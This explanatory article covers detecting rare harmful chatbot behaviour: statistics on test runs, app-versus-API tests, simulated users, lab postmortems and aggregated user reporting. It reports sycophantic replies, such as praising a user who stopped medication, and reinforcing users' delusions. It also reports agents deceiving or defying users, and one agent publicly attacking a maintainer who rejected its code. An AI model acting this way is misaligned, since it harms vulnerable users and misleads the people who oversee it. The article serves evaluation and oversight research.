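For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an engineer needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) runs, rounded up, where *p* is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a single run. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs takes 299 runs, and one that occurs in 0.1% takes 2,995. An engineer who tries only 20 runs has an 82% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of them.

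The same formula explains why honest users often can't reproduce what they saw. If the true rate was 1% and the nurse had asked her question ten more times, she would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing another demeaning remark, so a lab shouldn't count a failure to reproduce it against her.

If *n* runs produce no failures, the true rate is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*, because the chance of seeing no failures at a true rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n*. No failures in 300 runs therefore means the rate is probably below 1%, but it could still be above zero. A small number of failures also gives an imprecise estimate. Three in 300 runs suggests a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

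Rare behaviours matter because so many people use these products. If a service has a billion weekly users and one in a thousand of them puts the model in the relevant situation each week, that situation arises for a million people a week.

| Rate of the behaviour | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | People affected each week | Passes a 50% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 500,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 | No |
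| 1% | 299 | 10,000 | No |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 | No |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 | No |

OpenAI's safety bounty requires 50% reproducibility only for reports of hijacked agents. If a lab applied that threshold to every report, it would reject reports of a fault that affected 100,000 people a week and that an engineer could confirm in 29 attempts. The threshold is also unreliable for attacks that succeed about half the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of attempts, and if a reviewer made ten, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would succeed fewer than five times in 38% of tests.

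The cost of testing depends on the task. A lab can ask the nurse's question 2,995 times fairly cheaply. If the developer's job takes the agent 20 minutes, the same number of runs adds up to nearly 1,000 hours, though many can run at once.

Somebody also has to judge the replies. Suppose a language model does this and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of runs, then in 2,995 runs the model would flag about 30 harmless replies and three real failures, and a person would have to read all 33 to tell them apart. The lab should also write down what counts as a failure before starting, because people disagree. When 27 clinicians rated exchanges for Weilnhammer and colleagues, the correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange was only 0.41.

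### The chat app and the model behind it

Engineers and researchers usually test a model through an API, the connection that lets other software use it, because they can automate the tests. Users mostly type into an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways, using the API versions that OpenAI provides to match the models in ChatGPT.

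They began with 14 opening messages, including one about elevators that stopped on the floor the user had thought of, and others about vaccine contracts and staged UFO leaks. Another language model, Kimi K2, played an open-minded and trusting user who could be led into delusion but wouldn't start it. Each of the 56 conversations lasted 20 turns. For the tests in the app, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two assistants then graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as suggesting professional help. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3, and the scores below are averages per turn:

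| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o scored much worse through the API than in the app, and it suggested outside help about one fortieth as often. GPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, but with only 14 conversations in each condition, that difference could be chance. An engineer who tested only through the API would have overestimated the danger of GPT-4o in the app and perhaps underestimated the danger of GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish why the results differed. The app may have had different hidden instructions or filters, and OpenAI had also said it might send sensitive conversations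 to a different model.

The length of a test also mattered. One assistant noted that GPT-4o in the app had calmed the user and recommended professional help for the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh, so a five-turn test would have missed the escalation.

The date of the test made the largest difference. In an August 2025 test of GPT-5 through the API, there was roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In October, Kirgis and colleagues used the same 14 opening messages and the same API name, and the ratio was reversed. Different people ran the two tests, but GPT-4o's results barely changed between them, so an unannounced update to GPT-5 is a more likely explanation than a difference in method.

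Both models are old, and the study is small. The two assistants often disagreed, particularly about what counted as harmful advice. But the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact scores. If the sister's photographs show the ChatGPT app, engineers should test that app, with the version and instructions in use on the date of the photographs. The app tests used temporary chats, so they don't show how months of saved memory would affect the model's behaviour.

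### Turning a complaint into a simulated user

The sister has no conversation to replay, but a lab can still build a test from her description by having a language model play someone like her brother. Weilnhammer and colleagues developed one such method, SIM-VAIL. They created 30 user profiles by combining five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations.

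The researchers ran the conversations with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays a user according to written instructions and talks to the model under test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation as a whole. A conversation ended after ten turns or when Sonnet judged that the chatbot had failed. Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies, and scores generally rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, and Grok 4 the highest. Since a Claude model was testing Claude, the researchers repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 as user and judge. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still below the next best model's 3.02.

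To adapt this to the sister's report, a lab could write a profile of a man who sleeps little, believes a chatbot is conscious and wants help publishing a theory of physics. The judge would look for replies that call the theory a breakthrough, like the one in her photographs. The lab would need only the profile, with no private messages, and could run it against every new model.

Three conversations per profile are enough to compare chatbots across 30 profiles, but far too few to rule out a failure in one profile. If a profile produces no failures in three conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 63%. The lab would need about 300 conversations without a failure to be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%.

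The rate also would not apply directly to real users. SIM-VAIL instructed the simulated user to try to provoke a failure, so the result shows how easily a chatbot can fail rather than how often it does. The simulated user in the study by Kirgis and colleagues followed the chatbot's lead, which makes it a better model for estimating frequency. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested through APIs, without the apps' memory or hidden instructions, and ten turns are far fewer than the brother's several thousand messages. Clinicians found most of the simulated exchanges plausible, but no simulation can establish what the chatbot wrote to him.

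### Two investigations at Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of faults that users noticed before its own tests detected them. These faults concerned quality rather than harm, but the same parts of a product can cause both. For example, an instruction to keep answers short could lead a model to leave a warning out of medical advice.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the company's servers. From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers later raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The second bug produced the Thai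 or Chinese characters that some users had found in English replies. The third sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration, and could come and go depending on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its overall scores hardly changed. The bugs also had different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints seem contradictory. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load change, but nobody connected the two at first. Privacy rules slowed the work further by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

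The formula for the number of runs assumes that the runs are independent, which was not true of the first bug. Once a request had reached the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. An engineer could therefore have sent 299 test messages through a healthy server, seen nothing and wrongly concluded that the rate was below 1%. To avoid this, a lab should spread its tests over different servers, types of hardware and times of day.

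Problems in the product, not the servers, caused the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026. When *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on users' anger on 14 April, Anthropic had reversed two of the three harmful changes, and it introduced the third two days later, so the complaints could easily have looked like one continuous problem.

The bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning was the hardest to find, partly because it appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, and few tests would wait that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal version, and the other, a change to how the tool displayed reasoning, happened to hide the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. Its staff had been using a different version of the product from its customers,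 and it has since promised that more staff will use the public version.

Engineers found the harmful instruction about shorter answers by removing lines from Claude Code's system prompt to see what each one did. Several weeks of testing before release had shown no problem, but one test in a broader set now showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction immediately and now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt.

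### When a credible report won't reproduce

Suppose instead that the nurse's question produces no demeaning remarks in 2,995 runs. The lab can conclude that the rate is probably below 0.1% under the conditions it tested, but not that she was wrong, particularly if it retrieved the reported conversation from its own servers. It should mark the report "not reproduced" rather than "invalid", and record the number of runs, the model version and the settings so the next person doesn't repeat the same test.

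The engineer can then look for a missing condition, such as a saved note, an earlier message or a particular server. If that fails, the lab can search past conversations for similar cases. OpenAI uses language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models. OpenAI searches only the conversations of people who let it use their data to improve its models. A search like this might find other users who were insulted by a remark, but it would probably miss people like the brother, who was delighted with what he read.

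How long a lab keeps trying to reproduce a behaviour should depend on its severity. For a remark that causes brief distress, 299 runs might be enough. For a behaviour that could kill someone, even 2,995 runs without a failure would leave too much uncertainty, and the lab should consider a precaution that it can easily reverse. Anthropic took such a precaution in September 2025, when it undid the change behind the third server bug on Sonnet 4 even though it had been unable to reproduce the fault on that model.

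Even if a report remains unexplained, the lab can rerun the saved test on its next model, because a behaviour too rare to find in one version may be common in another.

### From a confirmed report to a regression test

A regression test checks whether an old fault has returned. For ordinary software, the test either passes or fails, but for model behaviour it has to measure a rate. If the nurse's question used to produce a demeaning remark 1.2% of the time, ten polite answers after a fix are almost no evidence that it worked, because the old model would have given ten polite answers 89% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below 0.1%, the lab needs about 2,995 runs without a failure.

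A rule that blocks a release after any failure would cause false alarms. Suppose the lab accepts demeaning remarks in up to 0.1% of runs, and the new model's true rate is 0.01%. A test of 2,995 runs would still produce at least one such remark about 26% of the time. After a single failure, the lab should therefore do more runs and block the release only if the larger sample puts the rate above its limit.

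The test should contain more than the original prompt. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that developers can tune models, even unintentionally, to do well on a fixed set of questions. For the nurse's report, a lab could add rewordings, related questions about housing or school, and other minorities and languages. It should keep some of these out of training. It also needs to check that the model still explains the vaccination schedule, because a model that refused to discuss Roma families would make no demeaning remarks but would be useless to her. Writing new prompts also means the lab doesn't have to keep her conversation indefinitely.

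Somebody has to make sure the test runs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised Anthropic's published test for the third server bug because it only printed its results. An engineer could use it to see the fault, but no automatic system would raise an alarm if the fault came back. Anthropic did add automatic checks for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

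For faults in the surrounding software, repeatable runs are better than large samples. Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixing the random numbers and replaying recorded tool results so that engineers can tell whether a difference comes from the prompt, the tools or the model version. The developer's case needs a repeatable test to check that the product always asks before deleting, and several thousand ordinary runs to measure how often the agent tries to delete the wrong files or gives a false account afterwards.

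Deployment simulation can catch faults that nobody has reported yet. OpenAI has applied it to about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before they could see any real data, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method still worked. But even a large sample can contain very few conversations about the problems of a small group. If one conversation in 100,000 were about Roma patients in Romanian, 1.3 million conversations would include only about 13 of them, and a remark that appeared 1.2% of the time would probably not occur in any. Every run of a test built from the nurse's report would include a question about Roma patients.

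## Finding patterns across many weak reports

One user's complaint that a chatbot is too flattering gives an engineer little to reproduce and may only reflect that user's taste. In April 2025, so many people made this complaint at once that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

### The flattering update

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication. ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". In other posts, it praised one user for getting angry at a person who had asked for directions, and another for steering a trolley away from a toaster and into several animals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that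 when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' votes contributed to the problem. During training, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to favour replies that score well. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

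The same preference probably explains why users who tried the update before its release liked it. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company trusted those users' votes and usage figures over its own staff's doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such doubts even when the votes and usage figures looked good.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions. The next day, three days after the release was complete, it began restoring the previous version. Complaints had shown that the April update was worse than the previous version, but the previous version was also too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

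### Which failures spread online

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* points out that this failure was unusually well suited to social media. It affected nearly everyone, the examples were often funny, and people could produce new ones in a minute. Likes and reposts on X brought the examples together, so anyone looking could see that many users had the same problem.

At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives and friends who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. These posts didn't lead to a similar rollback, partly because the problem was harder to fix. The paper suggests it was also because readers tend to see long personal stories as individual misfortunes rather than as evidence of a fault in the product.

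The nurse's complaint about a demeaning remark would probably not spread. Few people ask a chatbot about Roma families in Romanian. If 20 people read her post and each tried the question once, there would be a 79% chance that none of them saw the remark, assuming the invented rate of 1.2% used earlier.

### Aggregated individual reporting

The paper's alternative to relying on social media is aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate the system, and certain results lead to action. Users' friends and relatives can also report, and a report can describe weeks of behaviour instead of a single reply. The sister's report would therefore count, even though nobody can reproduce her brother's conversations.

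Two American systems show what analysing reports together can add. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. The researchers know of no enforcement or new law that has come from looking at the complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them. Two federal health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), whose staff pay less attention to any single report than to whether a side effect appears unusually often after a particular vaccine. When it does, the agencies investigate further and tell the people concerned.

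The administrator can be the lab, a customer or an outsider. A lab knows when it changed the model and can fix the model, but it can also ignore the findings. A hospital that uses AI to write up appointments can't change the model, but if doctors' reports show that it often makes mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and press the supplier for a fix.

Outsiders have the least information and must rely on public pressure. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from volunteers about YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the reports, and that people in non-English-speaking communities had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything.

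Deciding on the action in advance would have helped in April 2025. For example, before releasing an update, a lab could set the level of flattery complaints at which it would pause the release. Staff with doubts would then not have to persuade colleagues over a weekend to pause it despite good usage figures. To set that level, the lab needs a way to tell a real excess of complaints from chance variation.

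### Share of reports and share of users

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test of whether a group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users, where the administrator chooses β. If β is 1.75, a group that makes up 2% of users would have to send more than 3.5% of reports to exceed the threshold.

A group may send more reports because it suffers more harm or because its members report more readily. The report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events, separates the two. A group's reports per person equal its harmful events per person multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio. The same is true of all users together, and dividing one equation by the other gives:

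share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ overall report-to-incidence ratio)

The relative risk is how often the group suffers the harm compared with the average user. Suppose the administrator is willing to assume that the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the overall one. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then:

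relative risk ≥ β ÷ *b*

Dai and colleagues give an example in which *b* is 1.25, so each group reports harm at most 25% more readily than average. If a group passes the test with β at 1.75, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, which means its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

They also derive a minimum for the share of the group that has suffered the harm:

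share harmed ≥ (β − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is how often harmed members of the group report and *f* is how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate among all users. The formula works only if harmed members report more often than unharmed ones. If β is 1.5, *t* is 2 and *f* is 1, at least half the group has been harmed. The minimum would be much lower for a chatbot, because so few users report anything. In the earlier example of a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, about one user in 100,000 sends a report each week, but 1% of harmed users do, so *t* is close to 1,000. With the same β and *f*, the minimum is about one person in 2,000.

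The administrator can't work out *b*, *t* or *f* from the reports alone. A lab could estimate them by asking a random sample of users whether they had encountered a problem and whether they had reported it.

The lab also has to sort the reports before running the test. In the same example, the lab received about 17 real reports of a failure each day, along with 1,700 mistaken or irrelevant ones. Suppose a group with 2% of users meets the failure ten times as often as average. It would send about 3 of the real reports and 34 of the mistaken or irrelevant ones, or 2.2% of the total, which is barely more than its share of users. If a filter cut the mistaken or irrelevant reports to 17, the group's share would rise to 11%, and the pattern would be obvious.

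### Checking after every report

A lab wants to learn of problems as soon as possible, so it will check the figures every day. Repeating an ordinary statistical test this way makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over 20 independent tests is 64%. Daily checks aren't independent, because each one reuses earlier reports, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

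Dai and colleagues avoid this with a method based on betting. Imagine starting with $1 and betting on each new report that it will come from the group. After each report, the money is multiplied by:

1 + λ(*x* − *m*)

In this formula, *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, *m* is β times the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. Software adjusts λ as reports arrive. If the group's true share of reports is no higher than *m*, the bets lose money or break even on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality shows that the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, however often anyone looks. A lab that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm can therefore check after every report and act when the money reaches $20.

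If the lab watches 40 groups at once, it has 40 chances of a false alarm, so it waits for $800 instead. Suppose one of the groups is Romanian speakers, who make up 2% of users. With β at 1.75, *m* is 0.035. At the largest bet, a report from a Romanian speaker multiplies the money by 1.965 and any other report multiplies it by 0.965. If Romanian speakers send 10% of the reports, five times their share of users, the money would typically reach $800 after about 190 reports in total.

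The same calculation for smaller groups, each also sending five times its share, gives these rough figures:

| Group's share of users | Total reports needed | Reports from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 19 |
| 0.5% | 770 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 3,900 | 19 |

The lab needs about 19 reports from the group whatever its size, but a small group takes much longer to send them. Dai and colleagues note that if two groups are harmed equally, their test will find the larger one first. For a small group, a form in its own language could shorten the wait more than any improvement to the statistical test.

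### Results for vaccines and mortgages

The vaccine trial used real reports. Covid-19 vaccines slightly raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men. Doctors noticed individual cases in early 2021, but researchers established who was most at risk only later, partly by analysing VAERS. Dai and colleagues took the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis, put them in order of arrival, and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. They set β at 2 and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm.

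They compared the betting method with two versions of a simpler test, which counts a group's reports and raises an alarm when the count passes a limit plus a safety margin. The quick version has a smaller margin, and its guarantee against false alarms holds only approximately. The table gives the number of reports each test would have needed, with the date in 2021:

| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
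|---|---|---|
| Counting, quick version | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| Counting, strict version | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |

American regulators didn't authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May, so the tests found the pattern in boys later. Sixty-one reports is impressively few, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

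The mortgage trial was harder and used simulated reports. Its data were 2019 records of American loan applications, in which journalists had already found racial disparities. Harm meant being refused a loan despite healthy finances, and the trial compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The records include applicants' finances and whether they were refused, so the researchers could check whether a flagged group had actually suffered more harm.

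When people with healthy finances were the most likely to report a refusal, the betting test with β at 1.2 needed an average of 638 reports to find its first group, which had a relative risk of 1.70. Raising β to 1.8 increased the average to 16,425 reports, but the relative risk rose only to 1.98. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and then raising it, which doesn't invalidate the result.

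The results were worst when people with poor finances, whose refusals were more understandable, reported most. Some groups then had a report-to-incidence ratio up to 2.7 times the average. With β at 1.6, the quick counting test flagged groups with an average relative risk of only 1.05, so they had suffered hardly more than anyone else. The betting test did much better, flagging groups with an average relative risk of 1.71, but no test of this kind can detect a bad assumption about *b*.

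### Model versions and languages

Dai and colleagues apply their test to groups of people. A lab could also apply it to versions of a model, by comparing each version's share of reports with its share of conversations. This is only a suggestion, since nobody seems to have tried it.

Suppose a lab is gradually releasing a new version, which handles 20% of conversations but attracts 40% of complaints about flattery, twice its share of use. If *b* is 1.25 and the excess isn't due to chance, the new version flatters users at least 1.6 times as often as average. Conversations are a better measure of use than accounts, because someone who uses a coding agent all day has far more chances to see a failure than someone who asks one question a week.

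A trial of an update on a small number of users is a good time to look for patterns in weak reports. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If a trial included 1% of them, and one in 100,000 of those complained about flattery each week, the lab would receive 50 complaints a week. It could compare these with complaints about the existing version before releasing the update to anyone else.

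Once everyone has the new version, all the conversations and reports come from it, so the comparison stops working and the lab has to compare the present with the past. Suppose that five people a week usually write to say that the chatbot has revealed a great truth to them, and one week 20 do. If they write independently, the probability of this happening by chance is about one in three million. The lab would need to adjust for growth in its user numbers, but growth is unlikely to explain a jump this large in one week. OpenAI's leaders received a wave of such emails in March 2025, a month before the flattering update.

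The original test is easier to apply to languages, since language is a feature of the user. The main danger is that some groups underreport harm. If Romanian speakers report harm a fifth as readily as the average user, perhaps because the form is in English, they could experience a failure five times as often and still send only their normal share of reports. So although an alarm gives the lab a reason to investigate, the absence of one isn't evidence that a group is safe.

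### When a news story prompts reports

Suppose that a Romanian television programme explains how to report insulting answers from chatbots, and that Romanian speakers become three times as likely to report one. They make up 2% of users and receive insulting answers no more often than anyone else. Their share of the reports rises from 2% to 5.8%, which is 2.9 times their share of users. If the lab had assumed that *b* was 1.25 and set β at 1.75, the test would soon raise an alarm. The lab would conclude that Romanian speakers had a relative risk of at least 1.4, when it was really 1.

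The betting method does not protect against this, because Romanian speakers really are sending too large a share of the reports. The mistake is in the value of *b*. A deliberate campaign of complaints would distort the test in the same way.

The lab shouldn't discard reports just because they arrive after a broadcast, since the programme may have told people with genuine complaints where to send them. It could ask senders when the problem happened and how they heard about the form. If most of the new reports describe old conversations, people are probably reporting harm they hadn't reported at the time. The lab could also check whether reports about other subjects rose. If Romanian complaints about billing tripled in the same week, the programme has probably made viewers more willing to report problems of any kind. Neither check is conclusive, so the lab should still test the model itself.

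### How drug-safety agencies look for side effects

Medicines regulators have worked with voluntary reports for decades. Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. It receives more than 20,000 reports of possible side effects a year from patients and health workers, according to *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (Hankin and Bartroff, 2024). By February 2016 it covered about 2,800 drugs and other products.

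Many patients never report a side effect, and some drugs have far more users than others, so the number of reports is a poor measure of a drug's risk. One solution is to compare the share of each drug's reports that mention a particular effect. For example, a popular drug might have 2,000 reports, ten of which mention memory loss, while a rarer one has 200, eight of which do. Memory loss appears in 0.5% of the popular drug's reports and 4% of the rarer drug's, so the rarer drug is the one to investigate, even though it has fewer such reports.

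This comparison works even if most patients don't report, as long as they under-report every effect about equally. If they reported only one in ten cases of each effect, the rarer drug's share would still be 4%. The comparison fails when people report some effects much less readily than others. That is likely with chatbots, because a user who is insulted knows it, while the brother doesn't think anything is wrong.

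A lab that doesn't know how many people use each version could apply the same method to the share of each version's reports that concern flattery. But a sudden rise in other complaints can hide the problem. If 60 of 1,000 reports are about flattery, the share is 6%. If an outage then brings in 5,000 more reports, the share falls to 1%, although the model is as flattering as before.

Hankin and Bartroff developed a way to monitor thousands of drugs at once and tried it on reports of memory loss. They used the median drug's share of such reports as a typical level and the share at the 90th percentile as an extreme one. They simulated the flow of reports from yearly averages because the agency didn't release the dates of individual reports. In separate simulations, checking the data as it arrived needed 45–65% fewer observations on average than waiting for a fixed-size sample.

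Dai and colleagues' rule limits the chance of even one false alarm across all the groups, whereas Hankin and Bartroff's method limits the false discovery rate, the average proportion of alarms that are false. Limiting the false discovery rate suits an agency that can accept investigating a few harmless drugs to find more of the dangerous ones.

A lab might not need the change. If it watched 20 versions, 40 languages and ten kinds of complaint, it would have 8,000 combinations. Under the stricter rule, the betting money would then have to reach $160,000 instead of $800. But because the money grows by multiplication, a group like the Romanian speakers in the earlier example would need only about 340 reports instead of 190. Dividing the reports so finely would cause a longer delay than the higher threshold, because each combination would receive so few reports.

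Agencies can also compare reports with the number of cases they would expect anyway. For myocarditis, the expected number was at most about two cases per million vaccine doses. Labs have a similar problem with psychosis, because some users would develop it even if they had never talked to a chatbot. Demeaning remarks from a model have no such background rate, because they occur only when the model writes them.

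### Counting incidents on X

People outside a lab can search public posts, though they can't see the reports users send to the lab. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and found 698 incidents of AI systems deceiving or defying their users. Their search was limited to posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation.

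A cheap model then removed nearly 95% of the posts. The researchers instructed it to keep doubtful posts, because a later stage could remove posts kept by mistake but couldn't recover discarded ones. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining 183,420 posts and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score and assume an ordinary error when in doubt. A post needed at least 5 to pass, meaning that it contained clear evidence and that deception or disobedience was more likely than a mundane explanation.

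The researchers compared Claude's scores with those of two experts on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their joint scores at 0.77. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the researchers had picked the posts to include clear examples of each behaviour.

Next the researchers removed duplicates, because one dramatic story can produce dozens of posts. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that described the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. The researchers checked 14 viral stories by hand. A lab that counted incidents this way would be less likely to mistake a widely shared story for a widespread fault, though a story can still prompt other people to report their own incidents.

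Most of the 698 incidents were fairly weak evidence, with 516 getting the minimum score of 5 and only one scoring 8. In that incident, a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. But several companies released new agents during those months, and the study has no figures for how much people used them. If use of agents rose fivefold, the rate of misbehaviour per task might not have changed. People may also have become better at recognising such behaviour and posting good evidence of it.

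Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add others. Many X users work in technology, so the study probably found more reports about coding agents than about ordinary chatbots. Some developers can't share their employers' logs. It is often impossible to tell whether an agent pursued a goal of its own or misunderstood an instruction. A lab could answer the question about use fairly easily, because it knows how many tasks its agents carry out each month.

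### App reviews and version numbers

In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) tried to connect complaints to particular updates. They collected 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character AI, an app for talking to invented characters, posted between May 2023 and September 2025. Each review included the version of the app in use. They calculated the average rating for each version and marked any version whose average differed from the previous one's by more than 0.3 stars. They then studied the 53,927 reviews that gave one or two stars.

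Ratings rose and fell from version to version, and the falls were often larger than the rises. The 0.3-star threshold was roughly the average change between versions, so it picks out many ordinary releases. Chance alone could produce a change that large in a version with few reviews. If individual ratings typically vary by about 1.5 stars, two equally good versions with 50 reviews each would differ by 0.3 stars or more about a third of the time. A lab could fix this by using a larger threshold for versions with fewer reviews.

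The unhappy reviewers mostly complained about content filters, login failures, advertisements, crashes and worsening conversations. Phrases like "bring back old c.ai" were common. A small group wrote about addiction or mental health, and some warned that teenagers were especially at risk. Their reviews would hardly affect the average rating, so a lab would have to search for them separately.

Ratings can even move in the wrong direction. A new filter that stopped harmful conversations could prompt many one-star reviews, and a more flattering model could raise the average, much as thumbs-up votes rewarded flattery at OpenAI. The app's version number doesn't reliably identify the model either, because a company can change the model on its servers without releasing a new app. A lab, unlike outside researchers, could record the model version with each review or report.

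## Credit, payment and replies to reporters

A lab can't find patterns unless people send it reports, and it needs many of those people to write again when they notice something else. It can offer them money, public credit, faster review of their next report, protection from punishment, or a reply explaining what it changed.

### What bug hunters want

Most of the evidence on motives comes from bug hunters, who look for security faults in return for bounties. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. They turned the ratings into a "worth" for each factor. If two factors have worths *a* and *b*, the chance that a hunter prefers the first is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). The table gives some of the results:

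| Benefit | Worth | Problem | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | Slow or missing responses | 0.130 |
| Learning | 0.170 | Disappointing decisions | 0.120 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | Unclear scope | 0.082 |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.118 | Poor support from the bounty platform | 0.079 |
| Making others safer | 0.062 | Duplicates | 0.078 |
| Reputation | 0.048 | Legal threats | 0.028 |

By this formula, a hunter would choose money over reputation about 80% of the time, but would choose it over learning only 53% of the time. The low score for reputation surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had suggested it might matter as much as money. Career opportunities scored 0.091, so hunters may value public credit mainly for the work it leads to.

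Hunters learn largely by reading reports that companies have published; 18 of the 24 interviewees mentioned this. A lab could publish good reports of harmful behaviour, if the senders agreed, to show other people what to include.

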